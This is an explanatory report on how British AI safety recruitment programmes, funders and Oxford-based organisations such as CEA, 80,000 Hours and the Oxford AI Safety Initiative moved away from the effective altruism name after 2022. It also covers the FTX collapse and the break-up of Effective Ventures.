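# From effective altruism to AI safety: Britain's talent programmes after 2022

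## The effective altruist route into AI safety before 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, partly founded in Oxford, that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its followers compare problems as different as malaria and factory farming to decide which most deserves effort, which they call cause prioritisation. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. People can be involved in either without the other. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities and do not work on AI, and an engineer can work on AI safety without having heard of cause prioritisation.

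An argument based on longtermism linked effective altruism to AI safety. Many effective altruists came to accept longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously because so many people may yet live in it. On that view, existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-run prospects, outrank nearly everything else, and advanced AI looked like one of the largest. Very few people worked on the problem, so each extra person seemed very valuable. The movement therefore took an interest in field-building, which means adding people and institutions to a field rather than doing its research. Field-builders use the term "talent pipeline" for the steps that take a newcomer from first hearing of a field to a job in it.

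Most of the organised part of that pipeline in Britain before 2023 used the EA name. Much of it also belonged to one charity, Effective Ventures, which had its office at Trajan House in Oxford and hosted around ten projects, several of them jointly with an American sister charity. Effective Ventures was once called the Centre for Effective Altruism, but by 2022 that name belonged to one of its projects. This project, usually called CEA, supported local groups and ran conferences and an online forum. Another project, 80,000 Hours, is named after the rough length of a working life and advises people on careers that might do a lot of good. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was separate from the charity and was the largest funder of this kind of work.

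Grants and donations to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) rose from £18.6 million to £55.5 million in the year to June 2022, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022). Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy and individual donors. About £17 million of the 2022 figure was for a conference venue, Wytham Abbey, so funding for ordinary activity grew less than the total.

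### From a student group to a job

In October 2021, a third-year mathematician at Cambridge who wanted a useful career and had no particular view about AI could start with the university's EA group. Students ran most such groups in their spare time, but Oxford and Cambridge had some full-time organisers, and CEA wanted more. That autumn it advertised posts of at least two years for "campus specialists", paying £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain for someone with no work experience. In *A huge opportunity for impact*, CEA said it hoped each campus would start at least eight people a year on careers devoted to the world's most important problems.

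CEA based the salaries on a rough guess that one well-placed graduate adds $2 million of value a year, which it assumed would continue for 40 years. At a discount rate of 20% a year, this is worth about $10 million today. CEA valued ten such graduates at around $80 million rather than $100 million, presumably because it expected some delay before they reached such jobs. The figure leaves out the counterfactual effect, which is the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. Some of the ten would have reached such jobs anyway, and CEA accepted that correcting for this would shrink the total several-fold.

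CEA had better evidence than this for its interest in a few universities. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them in or near longtermist work, about what had helped them get there. Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups. But groups and discussion platforms together received only 10–20% of the credit across all 34 influences, while organisations received 60–70%. Open Philanthropy also mostly invited people whom it or its advisers already thought promising. As Rose acknowledged, the survey therefore shows almost nothing about students who attended the same meetings and later left.

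CEA dropped the campus posts in 2022 and referred organisers at top universities to Open Philanthropy, which had set up fellowships to pay them directly. One reason, CEA reported when it announced the change, was a survey that January in which full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated its help at 4.2 out of 7 on average and help from elsewhere at 5.1. Students would not have noticed the change, which affected who paid the organisers who bought them coffee and lent them books.

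In the new year she joins a reading group on AI risk. EA Cambridge runs it as part of a course that is already open to people far beyond the city, and offers discussion leaders £800 each.

EAGxOxford, held in March 2022, was one of the regional conferences supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It was for students and young professionals, and the organisers expected more than 400 of them for a weekend of talks, workshops and a career fair (*EAGxOxford 2022*, 2022). Tickets cost £40 but were free for students, and some attendees could also claim travel expenses. CEA ran the larger EA Global conferences itself. The default ticket price for the London conference that April was £400, with discounts available.

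People went to these events more to meet each other than to hear talks. CEA judged the October 2021 London conference, which about 900 people attended in person, by counting new "connections", meaning people an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. In-person attendees reported about ten each, according to *The best EA Global yet and other updates*. One regular attendee objected in the comments that doubling the number of beginners mostly produces beginners who know other beginners, and that the average participant had seemed less promising than in earlier years. The organisers largely accepted the criticism of the measure, replying that connections were a proxy and that they were still looking for a way to count the ones that proved useful.

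Someone at an effective altruism conference might be told to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. Its advisers held over 800 calls in 2021 and spoke to about half of those who applied, according to the charity's *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022). Donors to the charity paid for the service. Advisers would discuss cause prioritisation, among other things, so AI came up as the answer to a question about which problem to work on. A caller could in principle choose pandemic prevention instead. In *EA Survey 2022*, 58% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the things that had been important in drawing them into the movement.

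By the summer she has a degree but knows little machine learning. A grant would buy her time to learn, and the natural place to ask was the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, another Effective Ventures project. Its awards to people in her position were modest and for specific purposes. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists one batch that included $27,645 for a master's course at Cambridge, $85,530 to support a Cambridge doctoral student and $28,320 for eight months of research with a doctoral student at Oxford. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the master's application, wrote that he was generally in favour when "someone aligned wants funding to skill up". "Aligned" here means sharing the fund's concerns, and this counted in the decision, since he also noted that the applicant was not yet very knowledgeable or experienced.

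Applicants to the fund had a good chance of getting a grant. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that the fund had accepted 54% of the applications that passed an initial screening in the second half of 2021. From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid 327 grants and accepted 50% of the applications that passed screening, or 37% if quick rejections are counted.

Someone taking this route might first work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches how institutions should handle AI and trains people to work on it. GovAI left the University of Oxford in November 2021 and became another Effective Ventures project. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $177,000 towards setting up. By June 2022 it had chosen its first group of early-career fellows and begun hiring for one-year research posts, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK).

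In practice, people did not always follow these steps in order. The $28,320 grant went to Jamie Bernardi, who had finished a Cambridge physics degree in 2019 and then spent two years as a machine learning engineer at a start-up. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his college magazine, Bernardi (2023) says he began working part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, won the grant, and left his job intending to do a doctorate. Instead he met his future co-founders in Cambridge, took over their AI safety course, and in August 2022 helped found BlueDot Impact, a course provider, teaching newcomers at the start of the same route.

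The steps were also less independent of one another than they would have looked to a student. Open Philanthropy paid campus organisers and was a main funder of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours. It also supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Asya Bergal chaired that fund while working for Open Philanthropy, and Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for community-building, was a trustee of Effective Ventures. Bergal warned applicants not to treat the fund's decisions as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do, and there is no reason to doubt her. Still, a student who failed to impress this small group had few other sources of funding.

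### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist and donor, later went to prison. Two trustees of the charity Effective Ventures had ties to FTX's philanthropy. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity, but Effective Ventures had to repay about $4.2 million and was under investigation for well over a year. Funding for longtermist projects fell, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard so much that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have failed by its own ratings.

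### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Over the following years, much of this route lost the EA name. People describe this as AI safety "leaving" effective altruism, a phrase that covers at least four different events, any one of which can happen to an organisation without the others.

The simplest change is a new name. A programme is EA-branded if its organisers present it to the public as effective altruism, and AI-safety-branded if they present it as AI safety, whatever they privately believe. The name can change while everything else stays the same. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $509,543 for a summer research programme for students in Cambridge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*, a copy of the grant record. In January 2023 it gave £661,720 for the next round, by which time the organisers called themselves the Existential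 Risk Alliance. Neither name mentions effective altruism, so the renaming was not a move away from that label. However, two descriptions of the second grant differ. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* (2023), on the website of the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the grant under growing "the EA community". Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes the same grant as serving the community of people focused on "global catastrophic risk reduction".

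A spin-out, or legal separation, changes an organisation's contracts, trustees and bank accounts, but it need not move anyone further from effective altruism. When GovAI spun out of Oxford in late 2021, it moved into Effective Ventures, whose legal name was still the Centre for Effective Altruism. A project that later left Effective Ventures would legally separate from an effective altruist organisation, but might keep the same staff and funder.

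EA groups introduce students to poverty, animals, pandemics and AI, while AI safety groups cover only AI. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide drawn from the organisers of 13 AI safety groups, gives their number worldwide as about 70, up from nearly none a few years before, and says that many grew out of EA groups. Some founders may have lost interest in the rest of effective altruism. Others may have noticed that computer scientists who won't come to a meeting about charity will come to one about AI.

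Personal disavowal concerns what someone thinks, or at least what they say about themselves. The mildest form is to call oneself "EA-adjacent", a term for people who share much of effective altruism's thinking or company but decline the label. Regret and silence are weaker still. 80,000 Hours (2023) regretted having presented Bankman-Fried as a good example of one of its recommended careers, but it remained an Effective Ventures project. Bernardi, writing for his old college, mentioned his grant but not effective altruism or the EA fund that awarded it, perhaps only because the article was a four-minute read.

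### Four tests of continuity

Finding out how much of the 2022 route survived under other names requires examining the organisers, funders, participants and ideas.

For organisers, the evidence is where founders, staff and trustees worked before. Someone who ran an EA group in 2021 and an AI safety course in 2024 counts as continuity of people, even if they have since stopped calling themselves an effective altruist.

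The funding test is the share of a programme's income that comes from Open Philanthropy, under either of its names, and from EA Funds. This test can mislead, because a donor that funds most of a field will fund nearly everyone in it, including people who have never cared for the donor's philosophy.

Participants' routes are harder to trace. Our Cambridge student reached AI through an EA group, but it is unclear how many of her successors still do, and how many come from a computer science degree or a government department with no history in EA. Only surveys and admissions figures can settle that, and the programmes themselves collect most of them.

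The test of ideas depends on what newcomers learn and in what order. Students in 2022 learned about AI as the problem that ranked highest in a comparison of the world's problems. A course that opens with AI may have dropped that comparison, or its designers may have already made it for the students.

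## Why organisers stopped using the effective altruism name

Organisers who present their work as AI safety have mostly given one of four reasons. Some wanted to attract technical people who had no interest in effective altruism, and some feared for their reputation. Others thought AI safety had grown enough to need its own institutions, or that employers and governments would take a specialist body more seriously. There is fairly good evidence that the AI safety name reaches more technical people, but very little about what employers and officials think.

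### Reaching technical people

In January 2022 a few Oxford students founded a group on technical AI safety. Oxford already had an EA group, but they launched theirs as part of a student AI society. By September they had held nine talks, which drew 24 to 73 people each. On average, 69% of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Sixty-five people signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course that EA Cambridge also ran, and 57% of them had STEM backgrounds.

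*Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* reports that outreach about AI had reached a much larger technical audience than past outreach about EA or longtermism, and that the organisers had found it "surprisingly easy" to interest people in AI safety without appealing to either. It gives no attendance figures for the earlier EA events, so the size of the difference is unknown, and a talk about AI will draw computer scientists whatever the host calls itself. But the group did reach at least two people of the kind the organisers were looking for. They had never come across AI safety or EA before attending that spring, and by the summer they were on a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an American AI safety laboratory.

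The organisers later wrote in a note on the post that they no longer endorsed all of it and had significantly changed their objectives and thinking, but did not specify what they had rejected. They also made the longer document behind the post private. In the original post, they were already reconsidering their aim of getting more and better technical people into AI safety research, and they worried that recruiting people already "interested in AI" narrowed the range of opinion among attendees. None of this is a reason to doubt the attendance figures.

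At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the same people promoted AI safety and EA programmes with similar effort, and the AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications, according to *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), by an organiser who had previously run Stanford's EA group. Around two dozen olympiad medallists and students with serious research experience took part in the AI programmes, but very few did in the EA ones. The organiser thought the pattern at Cambridge was roughly the same, with a slightly lower ratio. The organiser acknowledged that this evidence is anecdotal, and it counts applications rather than careers, which are what matter. Many of the people the organiser expected to be most useful had come to AI through EA and would not have joined an AI safety group at the start.

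Besides the name, recruiting methods may also have put people off. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) argued that some EA student groups were driving away able people by trying too hard to sign up many newcomers. An AI safety group that recruited the same way would presumably lose some able people too.

Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, turned these observations into a general argument in a memo that she wrote in July 2022 for a retreat and published the following year. She wrote that newcomers usually went through effective altruism and longtermism before they reached AI, and that some dropped out at each step (Zabel 2023, *EA and Longtermism*). She argued that neither step is necessary if the danger from AI is large and close, because not wanting to die or lose one's family is reason enough to work on it. She asked readers to imagine that they had forgotten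 how they used to recruit people and had only just learned about the danger. She doubted that they would choose effective altruism as the main way in.

Zabel wanted to move a medium-sized share of effort away from EA recruitment for a few years while keeping the EA route strong. The best objection she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on existential risk who had been drawn to it by concern about existential risk alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. Jelle Donders replied that effective altruists will work on AI for as long as it looks like the most important problem, but people recruited to work on AI have no particular reason to leave if another problem becomes more important. How much this matters depends on how likely such a change is, and Zabel thought AI was unlikely to stop deserving a strong focus.

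### Reputation

Many effective altruists became reluctant to use the name after FTX collapsed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 398 of them between December 2023 and January 2024. In its *Updates on community health survey results*, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% said they had temporarily stopped promoting EA. People who had left the movement were unlikely to answer, so the true figures may be higher.

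AI safety specialists were also wary of the brand. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, wrote to 54 of them in 2023 and received 19 replies. A majority of respondents agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand, though a majority also thought that engaging with EA generally improved people's work on AI safety, for example by teaching them to set priorities sensibly. CEA chose whom to ask, which probably favoured people friendly to EA, so the respondents' support for dropping the brand is more striking than it would be from critics.

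Surveys of outsiders give less cause for alarm, mainly because so few have heard of effective altruism. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults, and 12% claimed to know the term. That figure is unreliable, since 8% also claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1–2% could even loosely explain effective altruism. Of these, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower. Among the people who understood effective altruism best, those who had heard of FTX gave it 4.4, against 5.6 from those who had not. But that comparison rests on a few dozen people, and those who follow financial scandals may differ from the rest in other ways.

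Rethink Priorities showed about 1,200 adults in Britain the names and short descriptions of several ideas. They liked AI safety slightly more than effective altruism. Longtermism came last by a wide margin, and the researchers estimated that about 70% of people would prefer "effective giving" to it if they had to choose. The sample was too small to detect subtle differences, and the results may depend on the wording of the descriptions. Still, the results give British organisers a strong reason to avoid the word "longtermism", and a modest reason to advertise AI safety rather than effective altruism.

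Students seemed mostly unaware of the scandal. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers on university campuses found 233 students who had heard of effective altruism, and only 13 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports these figures and adds that student organisers rated their worry about how others on campus saw their group at 3.8 out of 10. But the interviewers asked what effective altruism meant and where students had heard of it, so students with a low opinion of it may not have revealed it.

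None of these surveys sampled machine learning researchers or civil servants, who are more likely than the public to know about effective altruism and matter more to an AI safety programme. The closest evidence is second-hand and comes from Justen and colleagues, who asked their specialists how people outside EA who did important AI safety work saw the movement. The answers split evenly between favourable and unfavourable.

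### A field of its own

When few other people cared about AI risk, it made sense for an EA society to run a reading group on it. By September 2023, AI safety had grown so much that Barnes (2023) asked, in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, whether it and EA should become distinct fields. Most of the specialists who responded to Justen and colleagues wanted separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities. They were unsure about separate groups at the top 100, where there might not be enough organisers for both.

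Separation could also help the rest of effective altruism. Zabel noted that some people working on global poverty and animal welfare felt that the attention to existential risk was harming their reputations and crowding them out of the movement's conferences.

Another argument for dropping the name was honesty. Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that six of eight respondents thought much EA outreach problematically understated how far concern about existential risk motivated it. *The soul of EA is in trouble* disputes the idea that a turn to AI is simply more candid, arguing that organisers had genuinely wanted people to do the most good, all things considered, so the process of comparing problems mattered. "AI safety" was the more honest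 name if an organiser would have counted it as a failure when a student went through the whole course and chose to work on malaria.

The Oxford group also became more specialised. In summer 2024 its team, by then called OxAI Safety and Governance, left the AI society and became the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). OAISI explains that Oxford, especially its undergraduates, would benefit from an organisation devoted to AI safety research and education. It covers technical work and also governance, which the founders of the 2022 group had not set out to cover. It has run a two-week machine learning bootcamp called ARBOx, a reading group on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and weekly dinners where researchers discuss new technical work.

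OAISI had no effective altruism (EA) parent organisation to leave, and it does not seem to hide its members' connections to EA. One committee member says on the OAISI website that they became concerned about extreme AI risks through the EA community in 2022, and invites people from an EA background to get in touch.

### Employers and government

A student who hopes to work in a ministry may prefer a CV that mentions an AI safety fellowship to one that mentions effective altruism, which the interviewer may not have heard of or may associate with fraud. Zabel gave a similar example of someone who works on government policy and needs to look respectable, but belongs to the same movement as people who want to discuss whether insects are sentient. Each makes the other's work harder, though neither is doing anything wrong.

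There is some evidence that people in policy felt this more than others. In Justen and colleagues' survey, AI governance specialists agreed more strongly than technical specialists that the field should include many more people who are not into EA. However, each group had only eleven people, and three people belonged to both. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* passes on reports that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One co-author suspected that effective altruists in policy, like those elsewhere, overestimated how much outsiders cared.

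A specialist name may also help recruit people who already have careers. The specialists surveyed in 2023 most wanted the field to recruit information security experts, and many asked for policymakers and senior machine learning researchers. Such people have little reason to join a student movement about doing good. At the American universities described in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, graduate students and professors had engaged much more with AI safety groups than with EA ones. The organiser added that paying student organisers and renting offices looks odd for a group that talks about altruism, but less so for one that trains researchers.

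All of this comes from people in the field guessing what employers and officials think. The surveys include no answers from Whitehall hiring managers on whether they mind the name, though it would be easy enough to ask them.

### Whether FTX caused the change

If FTX caused organisers to abandon the name, they should have begun after November 2022. Several began earlier.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
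| Summer 2021 | The future founders of BlueDot Impact start considering new names for their Cambridge project |
| January 2022 | Oxford students launch an AI safety group inside an AI society |
| July 2022 | Zabel writes her memo on recruiting without the EA name |
| November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT 19 days later |
| By November 2023 | Open Philanthropy's "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team becomes "GCR Capacity Building" |
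| By January 2024 | 31% of surveyed effective altruists have stopped saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas |
| Summer 2024 | The Oxford group becomes OAISI |

The Oxford group is the clearest case, because its founders chose an AI society over the EA group ten months before the collapse and reported on the results two months before it. BlueDot's search for a name is weaker evidence that organisers wanted to avoid effective altruism, because the project needed a name that covered its planned courses on several global problems.

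The later renamings are harder to interpret. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) pointed out in November that several organisations had replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risk", including Open Philanthropy in the name of its team. He guessed that concern about public relations explained almost all of the change, and thought it somewhat deceptive if the people making it were still longtermists. Zabel replied that for her it was not mostly about public relations, and cited her memo from the summer before FTX failed. She added that she had since come to expect advanced AI sooner, which made her keener to talk about the risks directly. A technical AI safety researcher replied that they were not a longtermist and did not want a label that implied otherwise.

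Zabel's memo shows that she had other reasons before the scandal, but not how quickly she would have acted on them without the scandal. The same uncertainty applies to the movement as a whole. A few people had moved away from the name by the autumn of 2022, and many more did so over the next two years. FTX's collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation at almost the same time as ChatGPT made AI a subject of ordinary conversation, so dates alone cannot separate their effects.

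On campuses, interest in AI seems to have mattered more than FTX. The organiser at MIT had expected the scandals to put students off, but found that most regarded FTX as a story about cryptocurrency. The EA name also continued to attract people. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy et al., 2026) reports that 25% more people engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025. CEA has kept the name and paid attention to how to explain it. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) tested taglines for CEA's website and found that "doing good better" appealed to people less than "doing the most good". FTX probably had more influence on established effective altruists, who knew the people involved and had reputations to lose.

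### The argument over "EA-adjacent"

Matt Reardon, a supporter of effective altruism, argued in 2025 that people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" are mostly reacting to FTX. He observed that people who had happily used the effective altruist label before November 2022 now avoided it, while keeping the same beliefs, friends and jobs. He had also noticed senior staff at the AI company Anthropic playing down their links to the movement when asked, though he allowed that journalists might have quoted them unfairly.

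Concern for their reputations would explain why people distanced themselves from effective altruism, but not why they did it so clumsily. Anyone who asks about a person's ties to the movement probably knows enough to check the answer, so an evasive reply looks worse than the truth. Reardon attributed the behaviour to trauma. The movement had lost more than half of its expected funding within days, and its members came to imagine that the world blamed them, when most of the world had hardly noticed. The surveys of students and the public support him on that last point. He did not mind people leaving the label out of their outreach, but he objected to their denying the connection when someone asked directly. He also worried that each person who abandoned the name made it harder for others to keep it.

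Others replied that a label makes listeners discount what a person says. A baseball fan who predicts that his own team will win the championship is less convincing than someone who just follows the sport, and an effective altruist who warns about AI may have the same difficulty. This would be a reason to avoid the label even if FTX had never existed. Some people had different grievances, such as feeling let down by the movement's leaders or disagreeing with its usual views on AI. One participant recalled that even before 2020, many people in Britain who worked on effective altruist causes did not call themselves effective altruists. If that was common, FTX gave some of them a new reason to avoid a name they already did not use.

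Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent". He condemned the fraud at FTX but said it had no bearing on whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good and act on them. He had earlier urged effective altruists to simplify their pitch to newcomers by leaving out effective altruism and talking about existential risk, in an essay that Zabel cited as a forerunner of her own. He saw no contradiction between this advice and calling himself an effective altruist.

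One reply to Nanda came from an early supporter who had joined when the movement was about global poverty. They said they no longer felt any affinity with it because AI had taken over, and that FTX had played no part.

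## How organisations with Oxford roots changed their tie to effective altruism

An organisation that wants to distance itself from effective altruism has more to undo than a person does, since its ties may include a parent charity, a board, an office and years of published advice. Most of the Oxford projects changed some of these and kept the rest. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, changed little except its parent charity. 80,000 Hours left the same parent charity and narrowed its work to AI, but it kept its name and still openly uses effective altruist ideas. CEA kept its name and set out to make the name more popular.

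### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures' role as a shared home for projects grew out of CEA's operations team, which began to work for 80,000 Hours, EA Funds, Giving What We Can and the Forethought Foundation, a research group. The team separated from CEA at the end of 2021 and later took on organisations including GovAI and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. In September 2022 it renamed itself EV Ops because it now served many organisations. FTX failed two months later, so the scandal cannot explain why the team dropped the words "effective altruism".

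A project inside Effective Ventures had its own director and budget but was not a separate legal entity. Two charities, one British and one American, employed the staff and held the money, and their trustees were responsible for all of it. A new project could start work without setting up a charity, but it shared the legal problems of all the others. After FTX failed, the two charities paid its bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, which equalled everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The British charity paid $4.2 million of this. Until Effective Ventures announced the settlements in December 2023, donors to projects such as 80,000 Hours had some reason to wonder whether their money would go towards them. According to the announcement, *EV updates*, the projects could now raise money with confidence that new donations would not be spent on the settlements.

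80,000 Hours had already looked into leaving in May 2023, having considered it at various points over three years. In *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, it explained that it wanted governance and systems suited to its own work, and less exposure to financial, legal and reputational risks from other organisations. In November 2023 the British charity's trustees decided that every project should leave.

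Effective Ventures described its break-up as a way to "decentralize the effective altruism ecosystem" and expected it to take one to two years. Zachary Robinson, who announced it, intended to stay in the movement and was about to move to CEA, where he became chief executive.

| Organisation | New name | Legal separation from Effective Ventures | Narrower focus on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | No | 31 August 2024 | No |
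| GovAI | No | 15 November 2024 | Already worked only on AI |
| Forethought | Dropped "Foundation" | 28 February 2025 | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours | No | 31 March 2025 | Yes, from March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | No | 11 April 2025 | No |
| EA Funds | No | Merged into CEA on 1 July 2025 | No |
| CEA | No | Planned for the first half of 2026 | No |

Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and CEA did not disavow effective altruism when they announced that they were leaving Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can said that its mission and its focus on effective giving had not changed. In the year it left, Effective Ventures passed £4.9 million to Giving What We Can's new British charity. By the time it published *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), Giving What We Can had reached 10,000 pledgers and hoped to add about 1,500 more that year. Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, also continued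 to direct people to "the world's most pressing problems" in general.

Forethought changed more. In the accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) for the year to June 2025, a note on funds still says that Forethought "furthers and develops effective altruism and longtermism as ideas" and supports research into how to do the most good. The trustees' report in the same accounts instead describes research on how to manage a possibly rapid transition to a world with superintelligent AI. In its last months inside the charity, Forethought prepared papers on how governments might jointly oversee the development of advanced AI, and another called *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Forethought changed its focus before it became independent, so the legal separation did not cause the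 change.

EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* argues that an organisation that raises money and makes grants in several countries is very hard to run, and that EA Funds had the best chance of surviving inside CEA. The merger put a main source of small grants for AI safety under an organisation with effective altruism in its name.

Other parts of the Oxford network closed, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two University of Oxford research centres that had shared offices with Effective Ventures. Wytham Abbey, the conference venue, also closed because it no longer met its main funders' standard. Effective Ventures tried to sell the house at the price it had paid, then cut the price on expert advice and recorded a loss of £8.6 million. A buyer paid £5.95 million for it in November 2025,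 according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

At the start of 2026, CEA, which by then included EA Funds, was the only project left in Effective Ventures. The income of Effective Ventures' British charity had fallen from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in a year, and its average staff from 109 to 68. Its trustees expected to wind it up in 2026 or later. When a reader of CEA's progress report asked why it still needed to leave a parent with no other projects, CEA replied that the old structure required one chief executive in Britain and another in America, while the new one would need only one. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records $460,000 towards the separation, under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

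### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In March 2025, while still legally part of Effective Ventures, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The organisation thought a leading company could plausibly build such a system by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.

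80,000 Hours also argued that the risks were large and that relatively few people were working on them. It thought people could influence AGI more easily before governments and companies had settled the laws and norms around it, so a charity that wanted to help should move quickly. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had spread its effort over many others, and it concluded that its website did not convey how urgent it believed AI to be.

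80,000 Hours described the decision as "cause-impartial". It had promised to favour no problem in advance, not to give every problem equal attention, and its comparison now pointed to AI. It thought most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AGI, but still did not think everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on it.

80,000 Hours' focus on AGI changed some of its programmes more than others. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, so the change mattered less to them than to the podcast, which had covered many subjects. The job board would still list other jobs, because finding an extra AI vacancy does not stop anyone from also posting one at a malaria charity, but it would list them more selectively. Time spent writing about factory farming, however, could not be spent writing about AI. 80,000 Hours planned to keep its old articles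 online, perhaps less prominently, but told readers to expect no new ones on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

That still left some room for other subjects. Staff would ask how much a piece of work helped AI go better, rather than how much of it was about AI. Advice on preventing pandemics could qualify if AI made it easier to design a pathogen. 80,000 Hours also went ahead with a commercially published edition of its general career guide, partly because the text was nearly finished and the organisation already had a book deal.

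80,000 Hours kept its effective altruist ideas. Asked whether "EA values" still mattered, it answered "Yes!" It said that someone choosing between AI jobs, for example, still needs to compare the size of different benefits and consider what one extra person would add. It thought such habits were especially important at an AI company, where a well-meaning employee could do a lot of accidental harm. But it would do less to build the wider movement, and "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI. It pointed readers to other advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

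### Objections to the turn

Many readers accepted that AI deserved more attention but regretted losing the old 80,000 Hours. One of them, Rocky, wanted it to start the AI work under a separate name and keep at least a small version of the general service. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years earning trust and a high position in search results, and newer advisers could not quickly replace it. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI might arrive within five years, the world needed specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

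80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that its immediate problem was what to do with its existing staff and website. It agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important, and said the new strategy covered such work where it affected a world with rapidly advancing AI. It thought the break with the past was smaller than Rocky did, because it had told readers for years that AI was its top priority. It also conceded that a narrower service might lose some of its traditional audience and so reduce even its effect on AI.

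Another commenter asked whether a separate brand would protect 80,000 Hours' reputation as a fairly neutral adviser. A staff member answered that a new organisation would take too long to set up, and that an impartial adviser ought to tell people which problems it believes matter most. The answer is right about impartiality, since an adviser can compare all the options impartially and then recommend one. But readers also relied on 80,000 Hours to keep examining the options it did not recommend. If it stops, a student comparing AI with animal welfare in 2028 will be using recent research on AI and research from 2024 or earlier on animal welfare.

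The same difficulty applies to when 80,000 Hours would change its mind. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing direction and said it was still planning to identify warning signs. It said that evidence about the likely course of AI, or about how well its new strategy was working, might matter. It did not say how slow AI progress would have to be, or how few people would have to change career, before it reconsidered. It also did not explain how it would notice that another problem had become more important, when it had largely stopped looking into careers outside AI. It promised to review its goals after 2025, and its staff follow other people's research, so it would probably notice something as large as a pandemic, but it could more easily miss a slower change in the value of, say, work on farm animals.

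Some complained about the lack of warning. A student organiser who used 80,000 Hours to introduce newcomers to a range of causes had no obvious replacement ready. Others preferred a frank announcement to the old arrangement, in which effective altruist institutions presented several causes while steering people towards AI. Staff accepted that fewer people might now discover effective altruism through the site. One called this a real loss but thought the change was worth it. Another, asked what would happen if AI progress stalled, said that 80,000 Hours' reputation might well suffer and reduce its impact, but that the stall would be better for the world.

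### Who governs 80,000 Hours now

The legal separation of 80,000 Hours made much less difference to its readers than its shift in focus to AGI. When 80,000 Hours announced that the separation was complete, it said it did not expect independence to change its programmes.

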